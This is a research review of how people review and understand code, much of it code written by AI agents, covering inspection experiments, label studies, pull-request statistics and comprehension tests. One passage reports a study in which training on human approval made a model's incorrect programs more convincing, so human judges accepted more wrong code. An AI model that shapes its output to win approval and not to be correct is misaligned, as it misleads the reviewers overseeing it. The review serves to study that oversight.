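McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues (2009), in *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques*, gave 36 students about 200 lines of Java with 14 defects and one of three methods for reading it. Students with a checklist found 3.2 defects on average, and students who followed examples of how people would use the program found 3.4. But the checklist group also reported an average of 2.0 defects that did not exist, compared with 0.8 for the group that followed examples. Counting only real defects would make the two methods look about equal and hide this difference in false alarms, although with groups of 14 and 12 the difference may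 be chance.

The other inspection studies provide less information about thresholds. In the first experiment in his thesis, Dunsmore gave 47 students about 200 lines of code with ten defects and chose not to study false alarms. Baum and colleagues told participants that it was better to report a suspected defect even if they were not certain. That is sensible if the aim is to record everything people notice, but it lowers everyone's threshold, and some people will have followed the advice more than others. Differences in willingness to report uncertain defects may therefore explain part of the differences in defects found, and would make any relationship with comprehension harder to detect.

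Discussion seems to help reviewers rule out false alarms more than it helps them find defects. According to Dunsmore's summary of Votta's research, inspection meetings added only about 4% to the defects that people had already found alone. Land and colleagues found that meetings were most useful for telling real defects from imaginary ones. A reviewer who can check a doubt with a colleague can raise weaker suspicions than one whose every doubt blocks the change.

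### Why reviewers miss rare faults

In most inspection experiments, every participant reads faulty code. The students in the 2008 study read 126 lines containing 12 defects, or 95 per thousand lines. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that inspections of an IBM system found 38 defects per thousand lines, itself a high number. One of Baum's participants remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". At work, a reviewer may approve many sound changes in a row before seeing a seriously faulty one.

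When faults are rare, a reviewer has good reason to raise the threshold for rejecting a change. Suppose reviewer A moves from a team where one change in ten is faulty to a team where one in 100 is, and keeps judging the same way. In 1,000 changes, A will catch eight of the ten faulty ones and wrongly reject 198 of the 990 sound ones. A's colleagues will see about 25 needless rejections for every useful one, and will soon object.

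Signal detection theory gives the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts. On the scale where sound changes average 0, it is

threshold = d′/2 + ln(sound changes ÷ faulty changes) / d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all changes are faulty, the logarithm is 0 and the best threshold lies midway between the two averages. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.7 will then catch 80% of faults. If one change in ten is faulty, the best threshold rises to 2.1 and the same reviewer catches 33%. At one in 100 it rises to 3.6, and the reviewer catches 3%. The reviewer's understanding of code is the same in all three cases. A reviewer who treats a missed fault as much worse than a false alarm should keep a lower threshold than this, but it will still rise as faults become rarer.

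People do behave this way when they search pictures. In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked observers to look for tools in cluttered images. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. When tools were rarest, observers also gave up sooner, often before they could have searched the whole image.

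Both habits could carry over to code. Reviewers who seldom find anything may need more convincing that an odd line is a fault, and may also stop reading earlier. If the link in Baum's experiment between review time and defects found is causal, stopping earlier would make them miss more defects. But the size of the effect could be quite different in code review, because a large change can take an hour to review while a picture takes seconds to search, and because reviewers have other reasons to keep reading, such as learning what their colleagues are doing.

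The experiment on file position by Fregnan and colleagues came a little closer to working conditions, because nobody told the participants there were defects to find. But they knew they were in an experiment on code review, and none had just approved 50 sound changes, as a reviewer at work might have.

If coding agents make fewer mistakes than people do, reviewers may miss a larger share of those mistakes, though the total number missed could still fall. With the thresholds above, a reviewer who sees 1,000 changes would miss about 67 faults if 100 changes were faulty, but only about ten if ten were. Few faults can therefore reach users even when the detection rate is low, but only because the code's author made few mistakes.

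### Programs that AI systems wrote

Researchers can measure how well people detect defects in AI-written code by giving them programs already known to be correct or incorrect, usually from a large set of hidden tests. The defects are the model's own mistakes, so researchers don't have to invent any and guess whether they are realistic.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers, which included solutions to programming problems. They compared answers from before and after the model was trained on human feedback, a standard method that rewards answers people approve of. The training did not make the programs correct more often, but it raised the share of wrong programs that people accepted by about 18 percentage points. Wen and colleagues call these errors false positives. For a code reviewer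 they are missed faults, so the detection rate fell by the same amount.

The people who judged the programs before and after had the same kind of skill and the same limited time. Their detection rate depended on their ability to read code, and also on which mistakes the model made and how it presented them. Reviewers' detection rate on one model's code may therefore be a poor predictor of their rate on the next model's.

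In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also from 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. The model caught more bugs than the contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, but it also raised false alarms. Contractors who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms. Discussion in inspection meetings had a similar effect, mainly removing false alarms. The model was much weaker than those that review code now, so its detection rate is of historical interest.

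Some newer experiments do not record which defects reviewers find. Khojah and colleagues put faults into four Python files and gave 32 practitioners up to ten minutes to review each file. Labels attributed some of the code to an AI tool. The researchers were studying how people read code and told participants that nobody would assess their performance, so they did not score which faults participants found.

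Any such score depends heavily on how much time people have and whether they can run the code. A person with three minutes may not finish tracing even a short program. If people can run the code, the computer does the tracing and they have to choose inputs that would expose a fault, such as 0 for `last_n`. A reviewer who traces slowly but is good at thinking of unusual inputs might therefore do badly in an experiment on paper but well in one that lets them run the code.

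Coding agents usually run tests before they submit a change, so reviewers at work mostly see the faults that the tests missed. Researchers often insert swapped arguments and faulty conditions into code, which a decent test can catch. If an agent misreads what the managers wanted, the mistake will often survive because the agent's tests may be based on the same misreading. People's accuracy on short programs with precise instructions may be a poor predictor of how often they would catch such a mistake.

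### Which competency predicts detection

The evidence does not show whether tracing, summarising, recalling or answering questions best predicts how many defects a person will find. The students in the 2008 study modified code, which draws on several of these skills at once. Baum's memory test used letters and sums, so it measured general memory capacity rather than recall of code. The link between scores on that test and finding delocalised defects suggests that reviewers need to remember one part of a change while reading another, which a quiz on a single function would not test.

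Skill at summarising code is a plausible predictor of finding defects, because a reader who can state what code does can compare that with what it was meant to do. But when Dunsmore had readers write a specification of each piece of code as they inspected it, they did not find significantly more defects than readers who worked in their own way. Judging whether code is correct is even closer to what a reviewer does, and a test of this that used realistic changes would measure defect detection directly.

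Experience complicates all of these comparisons because it seems to affect both comprehension and defect detection. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) collected studies of programming experience and found that they largely support the idea that it affects comprehension. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites work by Porter and colleagues, who found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review would find, and that changes to the review process made a negligible difference.

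Comprehension and detection could therefore be correlated because experienced people are better at both. If experience had a correlation of 0.6 with each, the two would have a correlation of 0.36 with each other (0.6 × 0.6), even if understanding a change did nothing to help people find its faults. A company could still use a quiz to identify stronger reviewers, much as it could use their years of experience, but it could not conclude that a reviewer who passed a quiz on one change was more likely to have caught the fault in it.

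Researchers could test whether understanding code predicts finding its defects by having each person review, say, 20 changes and answer questions about each one. They could then see whether the same person catches more faults in the changes they understand better, so differences in experience between reviewers wouldn't affect the comparison. The questions would have to come after the verdict, since asking how the code handles an order of exactly £50, for example, could lead the reviewer to the fault. They would also have to avoid the fault itself, because otherwise the comprehension score would partly measure whether the reviewer had found it.

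## How people review changes they know an AI wrote

A reviewer who knows that an AI wrote a change might read it with more suspicion, or might trust it and read less. Comparing reviews of AI-written and human-written code at work cannot fully settle which happens, because AI agents may be given different tasks than people and may write in a different style. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing people the same code and changing only its stated author.

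### The same code with and without a label

The eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues used four Python files written entirely by people, taken from versions of popular open-source projects that predate ChatGPT. The researchers chose seven passages and showed each one to some participants with a label and to others without. The label named a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced the code.

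Participants looked at the passages for longer when the label was present. The label added about five seconds for a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, and about 15 seconds, an increase of 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference for code that people could read quickly.

The eye tracker also measured saccades, the jumps the eyes make between resting points. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of close, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of scanning or skipping. The label did not change the length of the jumps. The researchers conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although many said they had.

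However, jump length is a rough measure of thoroughness. A long jump may mean that a reader skipped the lines in between, or that they were tracing a value from the line that sets it to a line far below that uses it. Extra time is also ambiguous, since it may reflect care or confusion. Gaze data can show which lines a reader never looked at, and so can't have understood, but not what they understood of the rest.

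The researchers had every participant's comments and verdicts but did not score which of the planted faults participants found, so the study does not show whether the extra 15 seconds helped anyone find a fault.

### What reviewers look for

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic but poor style, so they checked whether the code was readable and consistent with the rest of the file. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One developer expected tests to catch most human mistakes but thought AI-generated code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

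Either expectation could lead a reviewer to focus on the wrong things. Someone who assumes that the logic is sound may spend the whole review on names and formatting. Participants' accounts of their attention also did not reliably match where they looked. One test manager, who trusted AI more than people, reported paying little attention to the labelled code but spent longer on it than on the rest.

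Fourteen participants used the prompt in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched. Seven treated it as documentation, usually reading it first to learn what the code was for. The other two did both.

A reviewer can use the prompt as a requirement to check the code against, or as documentation of what the code does. Suppose the prompt for the online shop's `last_n` function had been "return the customer's latest n orders, newest first". The function actually returns the oldest of those orders first. A reviewer who treats the prompt as a requirement can notice the mismatch. A reviewer who treats it as documentation may believe that the newest order comes first, because the prompt describes what somebody wanted rather than what the code does.

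The prompt also complicates the main result. The unlabelled code had no prompt, so people may have spent some of the extra time comparing the labelled code with its stated purpose, which they might do whoever wrote it. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding a one-line statement of purpose to the unlabelled code.

### Earlier experiments with labels

Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues (2020), in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when the experimenters presented a patch as machine-generated. The length of the reviewers' eye jumps did not change, as in Khojah's later study. Khojah's participants had no tests to look at, so in an ordinary review they might have spent some of the time they gave to labelled code on the tests instead.

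Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 students check and repair code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only some of them where it came from. Those who knew searched more and looked back and forth between code and comments more often. Telling people mattered because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports, developers in the study could not reliably recognise machine-generated code unaided, though they saw only short fragments.

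*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other experiments, which tested whether reviewers accept a change. Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests that supposedly came from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine's slightly less often, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predated large language models. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, and varied its stated author and complexity. The AI label had no clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

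Labels therefore seem to affect where people look, and for how long, more than what they decide. The best sign that labels can improve performance is Tang's experiment, in which students who knew the code's origin did better on some measures. But those students were repairing the code, and repairing code gives a reader more chances to discover a misunderstanding than approving it does.

Any effect of the label may also fade as AI-written code becomes the norm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label that nearly every change carries. This may have happened to one of Khojah's participants within an hour-long session. The engineer soon decided that "it's all code" and reviewed the labelled parts like the rest.

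### How many agent-written changes a person reviews

Experiments assign a reviewer to every change, but projects often leave some changes unreviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in popular GitHub projects, and compared agent-written and human-written changes within projects that had both.

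| Recorded review | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI systems only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI systems | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

Only about 16% of the agent-written changes in the full set have any recorded human participation. Within the shared projects, however, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agent-written changes and 30.8% of all human-written ones. The low figure for the full set probably has more to do with which projects use agents, and how they use them, than with reviewers avoiding agents' work.

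These figures understate human review, because someone can read a change, approve it and leave no comment. Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish a silent approval from no review, so they counted both as unreviewed. They also didn't measure the size or difficulty of the changes, and a project may need less human review for an agent's spelling corrections than for a new feature.

What people wrote differed more between agent-written and human-written changes than how often they took part. In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. The researchers' category for human review also includes remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so not all of the remaining comments assessed the code. A company that counted human comments as a sign of oversight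 would therefore be including instructions and polite remarks as well as assessments.

### Fewer questions and longer conversations

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, dating from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers started 116,874 conversations about human-written code and 6,519 about agent-written code. AI reviewers started the rest.

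A language model sorted the opening comment of each conversation by type. Its labels agreed well with those a researcher gave to a sample of 383 comments (Cohen's kappa = 0.85). One type, which the researchers call Understanding, covers questions about context, design decisions or what the author meant. One reviewer, for example, asked why a change removed a particular credential from the tests. Such questions made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code and 17% of those on agent-written code.

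Conversations about agent-written code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code. The difference is small in absolute terms, about 1.97 comments on average compared with 1.76. Agents often reply when a person comments, so some of the increase may be the agents' own replies. Other exchanges required real effort from the reviewer. In one conversation of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, but later replied that it couldn't create one.

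Most comments on agent-written code concern its quality in a broad sense. About half of the opening comments in both groups suggested improvements to clarity, style or structure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. Reviewers often raised documentation, restructuring, style, tests and security, as well as whether the code worked. A reviewer can make many of these comments without knowing what the code does. For example, a reviewer can ask for a clearer name than `n` without noticing what happens when `n` is 0.

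### Why reviewers might ask fewer questions

The fall from 31% to 17% in the share of comments that were questions may mean that reviewers try less hard to understand agents' code. The number of questions could have stayed the same if reviewers wrote more comments of other kinds, but the total number of comments would have to be about 82% higher. Agents may also have worked on different kinds of change, since Zhong and colleagues didn't match the two groups by size or purpose.

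If the fall is real, it may be because agents' code needs less explaining. Agents readily write long descriptions, and a small routine change may raise no questions. But roughly half of reviewers' comments pointed out a weakness, whether the code was written by humans (54%) or agents (50%). Practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* also complained that agents' changes were hard to follow. Of the 158 who explained why such changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 30% mentioned unclear intent. The survey had asked what made approval harder, which invites complaints, so these figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

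Reviewers might also have become less curious. Asking a colleague why they chose a design is partly a way to learn from them or teach them, and neither applies in the same way to an agent. Some respondents said they now write shorter, blunter comments and explain less. But respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time each took, and they ranked running the code and checking its surroundings higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, and working out the intent from the description lower. If their answers match what they do, they still want to understand the code but no longer expect the description to help.

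A third possibility is that reviewers see no author worth asking, and the style of their comments supports this. By Zhong and colleagues' categories, 43% of comments on human-written code contained a question, compared with 23% on agent-written code. Suggestions with neither a question nor a criticism made up 12% and 33% of comments, respectively. Reviewers seem to give agents instructions where they would have asked a colleague to explain their thinking. One survey respondent wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to" and that they had to work out anything odd for themselves.

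Some reviewers may already know what a change is for because they requested it, as would someone who had asked for free delivery at exactly £50. When an agent's account opens the pull request, the researchers would count the person who requested the change as a reviewer if that person commented on it. A large share of the human comments were instructions, which suggests that many of these people were directing the work as well as checking it.

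The last two explanations fit the evidence best. A reviewer who requested the change may understand its purpose without asking anything, but an independent reviewer who asks nothing because nobody can answer still doesn't fully understand the change, and must work it out by reading, guess, or approve it anyway. Researchers could tell these cases apart by recording who requested each change and asking reviewers to state its purpose.

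Mislabeled authorship adds some uncertainty to all of these comparisons. Many people submit an agent's code from their own accounts, and *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in one dataset carried explicit signs of AI authorship. Duma and colleagues removed the 1,044 such cases they could identify before making their comparison. If any others remain and reviewers treat them like other AI-written changes, the true differences are larger than the measured ones.

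### The evidence reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, because records of comments can't show what persuades a reviewer to approve. More than three quarters of the practitioners had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they started with less trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, 24% with the same trust, and 11% with more.

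| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Simulate difficult logic in their heads | 56.4% | 46.2% |
| Ask for clarification of difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
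| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval while part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents say they use tests more when reviewing AI-written changes but are less willing to approve them on the basis of tests. These answers are compatible because an agent that misreads the task may make the same mistake in both its code and its test. Running the test can show a reviewer that the code does what the agent intended, but the reviewer may still want to think through a specific case, such as an order with a voucher, before approving.

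*Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports other answers from the same 239 people. Of these, 66.5% said they want an AI-written change to pass its automated checks before they start reviewing it, and 56.9% want a clear description. Passing the checks was seldom enough for riskier changes. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed. For restructured code that is supposed to behave as before, 52% were likely to accept it from a person and 20% from an AI system. For minor tidying, the figures were 86% and 74%. The researchers treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI mentioned additional human explanation and always came second.

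Respondents rely more on reasoning through the critical cases for AI-written changes, but fewer of them trace the logic in their heads. These two answers are harder to reconcile. Respondents may be choosing the critical cases themselves and running the code to see the results. That would be sensible, since choosing the input 0 for `last_n` is the difficult part. Or they may have described the standard they aim for in one answer and their habits in the other.

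The drop in requests for clarification also needs careful interpretation, because the survey asked about clarification from "the author" of human-written changes but from "the human prompter" of AI-written ones. Some respondents may have thought the prompter would not know the answer, which would support the idea that reviewers see nobody worth asking.

Self-reports about these habits vary a great deal with the question. Almost two thirds of Khojah's participants said they reviewed labelled code by the same criteria as other code. In a survey of 203 users of coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*), only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as others. Khojah's participants were describing a review they had just done, while Wu's respondents were choosing from a list that included several kinds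 of extra care, which makes it easy to tick one.

Reviewers also seem to describe stricter standards than the records show them applying. More than half of the survey's respondents say they approve AI-written changes only once they can reason through every critical case, yet most of the agent-written changes that Duma and colleagues counted show no sign that a person looked at them. Part of the gap comes from reviews that left no record, and part from differences between the people surveyed and the projects studied. Reviewers who volunteer for a survey about trust in AI-written code may well be unusually careful.

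### Who bears the cost of review

A reviewer can need an hour to check a change that an agent produced in minutes. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said that more pull requests need review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. A quarter described careless AI-generated submissions from newcomers as a major problem.

The researchers argue that how much work the reviewer has to do depends on what the submitter leaves undone. If the shop's developer explains the £50 rule, tests an order with a voucher and can answer questions, the reviewer mainly has to check that work. If the developer forwards the same code from the agent without reading it, the reviewer has to discover the rule, devise the test and work out why the code was written that way.

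Asked what makes them postpone or skip reviewing an AI-written change, 65% of survey respondents chose a vague, generic description, 51% chose a very large change that nobody had split up, and 51% chose missing tests for new behaviour. About 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code before they begin reviewing. Projects have also written similar conditions into their rules. The survey paper summarises work by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

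Such rules can burden people who did nothing to prompt them. A newcomer who used an agent responsibly may wait longer for a review, and one who used no AI may face the same suspicion. According to the same summary, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects merged was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the changes that were not merged presumably deserved rejection, so the figure does not measure unfairness.

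### Whether AI-written code is harder to review

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that people need to understand a system better when they work with AI than when they work without it. Someone who changes unfamiliar code by hand, Spinellis reasons, has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. But when an AI-written change has passed its automated tests, a reviewer can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it.

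Reviewers could always approve a human-written change without understanding it, but its author had to understand it to write it. When an agent writes the code and one person approves it, the change can reach users without anybody having had to understand it. Half of Wu's respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Most of them were probably thinking of code from their own agents. Their answers confirm that people can approve code without fully understanding it, but these respondents knew they didn't understand, whereas Spinellis is mainly worried about people who mistakenly think they do.

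Spinellis relies on psychology for that. People with little skill in a task tend to overrate their performance, and people in general think they understand how things work better than they do. The second effect, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, was found in a study in which people tried to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers. Code could easily produce the same illusion. A developer might feel sure of understanding `items[-n:]` without realizing that it returns the whole list when `n` is 0.

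The studies of reviewers support this part of the argument only indirectly. Khojah's participants misjudged how they had read the code, and most of the reviewers in the earlier experiment on file order denied an effect that the results showed for one of the defects. Both errors were about the participants' own behaviour. To show the illusion at work, a study would need to have people rate their understanding of an AI-written change and then test them on it, and none of these studies did that.

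Spinellis also argues that faults in AI-written code are hard to see because language models produce what is most probable, so even their wrong code looks right. In Wu's survey, 51% of practitioners said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Experimental support comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that people accepted more of a model's wrong programs after its developers had trained it on human approval. This result suggests there is another cause too, since the model produced probable text before and after the training. It also suggests that the difficulty could grow or shrink as companies change how they train their models.

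The evidence mostly suggests that an AI label makes people trust code less and look at it more. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them too little, would have the opposite effect. Reviewers looked longer at labelled code, students accepted slightly fewer changes from a machine, and most survey respondents reported less trust in AI-written changes. Singh's large experiment found no clear effect in either direction.

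Reviewers who distrust the agent that wrote the code may still show automation bias toward the checks that the code passed or an AI reviewer that found nothing wrong. In the reviews observed by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, one team lead admitted trusting the automated checks when a change was very large. Experiments that label only the code would not detect this bias. A better test would hold the code constant and vary whether participants see a clean report from an AI reviewer.

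Spinellis ends by urging reviewers to be more vigilant. Khojah and colleagues found that company policies often give the same advice without explaining what to do, so engineers improvise. Some compare the code with its purpose, others check its style, and many review as usual but feel they are being careful. An instruction such as "try an order with a voucher" gives reviewers something specific to do.

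### Traces of tracing, summarising and recall

None of these studies was designed to measure the competencies used in comprehension experiments, but their records contain some evidence of them. Most of Khojah's participants said they read from top to bottom and followed calls into other functions, which is tracing. An eye tracker can confirm that someone's gaze moved from the call to the function, but not that they kept track of the right value.

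Tracing code by hand leaves evidence in a repository mainly when it finds a fault. A comment such as "this returns every order when `n` is 0" is good evidence that somebody worked through that input or ran it. A reviewer who traced ten inputs correctly and found no fault would have nothing to write, so counting such comments would favor reviewers who were given faulty code.

Review comments show failed attempts to summarise a change more clearly than successful ones. Reviewers who ask why a change exists have noticed that they can't state its purpose, so the comments that Zhong and colleagues label Understanding mark gaps that reviewers recognised. If reviewers write fewer of these comments, they could have fewer gaps, be less aware of them or have less hope of an answer. Reviewers seldom write down a successful summary, because they have no reason to when the change already has a description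 of what it does.

The records contain the least evidence about recall. Khojah's participants had the code on screen throughout, and the surveys did not test anyone's memory. Some participants returned late in a review to passages they had already read, but these eye movements don't show whether they were forgetting the passages or remembered them well and wanted to compare them with something new.

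## What developers understand of code an agent wrote for them

Developers who ask an agent for a change are usually the first to review it, but researchers have rarely tested how well they understand the result. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of the 95 experiments collected by Wyrich and colleagues measured how well participants understood their own code.

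Each participant in these experiments ends up with a different program, so researchers can't write questions about it in advance. Two teams had a language model write questions about each participant's program as soon as the participant had finished it. Other teams asked about code or tools that all the participants shared.

### Recognising, explaining and predicting one's own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses with 25 squares. One group worked with an agent that edited their files and showed them each edit to accept or reject. The other group had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the game themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, so the experiment compares two kinds of AI help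 and doesn't show how students would have done without any.

Students did not know they would be questioned. After submitting the game, they answered 12 questions without seeing their code, except for any snippets included in the questions.

Six questions tested recall. In three, students picked from a list the names that appeared in their code. In the other three, they saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and chose the one from their own program. For the online shop's change, this would be like choosing between `total >= 50` and `not total < 50`, which give free delivery to the same orders.

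The other six questions tested reasoning, with the relevant snippet on the screen. Three asked about purpose, for example what the function that draws the board is for. This is close to summarising, although choosing a summary is easier than writing one. The remaining three asked what would happen if the snippet were changed. In one, the status message on the page got a new label but the code that updates the message still looked for the old label, so the message would never update. Students had to follow the effects of the change through the program, which is mainly tracing.

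| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: names that appear in the code | 70% | 79% |
| Recall: which of two equivalent snippets is theirs | 59% | 96% |
| Reasoning: purpose of a snippet | 63% | 86% |
| Reasoning: effect of an alteration | 74% | 75% |

The gap was by far the largest in recognising snippets. Agent users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could barely tell their own code from an equivalent. The gap was also large on questions about purpose. Agent users showed no clear deficit only on the questions about alterations.

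Balepur and colleagues suggest that the alteration questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with agents still understand how their website behaves. The first explanation seems unlikely because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The second is plausible, since students could try out the game as they built it. However, the scores are compatible with agent users doing anywhere from about 18 percentage points worse to 16 points better on the alteration questions, and from 8 to 38 points worse on the purpose questions. These ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that using the agent harmed one skill but not the other.

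It is also odd that agent users did worse on purpose questions, because they could read the snippet and had done about as well as the chatbot users on an earlier web programming quiz. The chatbot users may have done better because they had just spent most of an hour practising. One purpose question asked how a style rule determines which parts of the page it applies to, which anyone who knows the styling language can answer without having seen the program. The gap may therefore partly reflect what chatbot users learned about web programming in general.

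Agent users also had more code to understand. Their main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, probably because their games met more of the requirements. The gap in comprehension remained after Balepur and colleagues accounted for how complete each game was.

Agent users seem to have been aware of the problem, since they rated their understanding of their code lower than chatbot users did. Across both groups, these ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. This is some evidence against Spinellis's concern that people mistakenly believe they understand AI-written code, at least when they have just watched an agent write it. Agent users still preferred the agent, and one student wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

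### Answering with the code open

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) let participants look at the code while answering questions about it, as developers at work usually can. The 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one with none. The tasks included writing a program to manage a list of gifts and adding features to the game Snake.

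After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote questions about the participant's code, and the researchers later discarded those that were trivial or made no sense. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could reread their code, but couldn't use AI or search the web. Depending on the question, they had to find where the program did something, such as calculating how long a game had lasted, explain the program's logic, or justify a choice they had made.

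The median score was 87.5% after working with AI and 100% after working without it, a difference of only about one question, since participants had about eight valid questions per task. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task, the participant's experience and other differences, the chance of a correct answer was about 6 percentage points lower after working with AI, with a plausible range of 1 to 11.

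The drop was statistically significant for explanation questions but not for questions about where something was. The two estimates were close, however, so AI may have affected both kinds of answer about equally. Some explanation questions were also harder for AI users for a reason that has little to do with reading code. For one, participants had to name the method they had used to compare dates and answer "why did you choose it?" Someone who had accepted Copilot's method would have to work out a reason afterwards.

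One feature of the experiment could exaggerate the drop, and another could understate it. Participants completed a median of 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it, so those without AI answered questions about smaller programs, which may have contained only the easier parts. The statistical model adjusted for the number of lines but not for which parts people had finished. However, people who worked without AI often answered every question correctly, so the questions could not measure how much more they knew. Martin-Lopez and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for this reason.

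The average also hides a lot of variation. Bachelor's students scored 82% with AI and 85% without. On the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch, master's students averaged 55% with AI and 93% without. Only 12 master's students did that task, some with AI and some without, so a few strong or weak students could have produced much of the gap.

Recordings of the sessions show that participants switched between the questions and their code more often after using AI, even allowing for the length of the program. They may have remembered less and made up for it by rereading. They took a median of 14 minutes to answer, compared with 11 without AI, but the difference disappeared in stricter analyses, so it is not clear that any extra rereading slowed them down.

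At work, people more often add to a program that others wrote than start a new one. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had 18 graduate students add two features to an existing web application of 3,818 lines, one without GitHub Copilot and one with it. Their code passed 84% more tests with Copilot. The students then answered questions about the existing application, such as which function to examine for a given bug and what would happen after removing a piece of code.

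Students scored 55% with Copilot and 61% without, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with that of Martin-Lopez and colleagues, because the gap in their model was also 6 percentage points, and a study of 18 people could easily fail to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. Average scores with Copilot were lower on four types of question and equal on the fifth.

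Every student worked without Copilot first, so by the time they used it they had seen more of the application but were probably more tired. Qiao and Haque expected the extra time to help, but it had no visible benefit.

There was also no clear relationship between how well students understood the application and how many tests they passed. The correlation was 0.35 without Copilot and −0.25 with it, but with so few students, either true correlation could be zero, and the two could be equal. Still, the students with Copilot passed far more tests without understanding the application any better, so passing more tests was not a sign of better understanding.

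### Learning a tool for later use

Understanding one program is different from learning things that will help with the next one. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this kind of learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 regular Python programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library none of them had used before, which runs several operations at once. Half had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

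The quiz was about the Trio library, so participants could do well without remembering their own programs. It covered finding errors in code, reading code and the ideas behind the library. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had not. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not make participants significantly faster.

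The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so the pattern needs confirming. If it holds, using AI to write code may weaken people's ability to find errors, the skill they need most when they check code later, even if they can still read the code.

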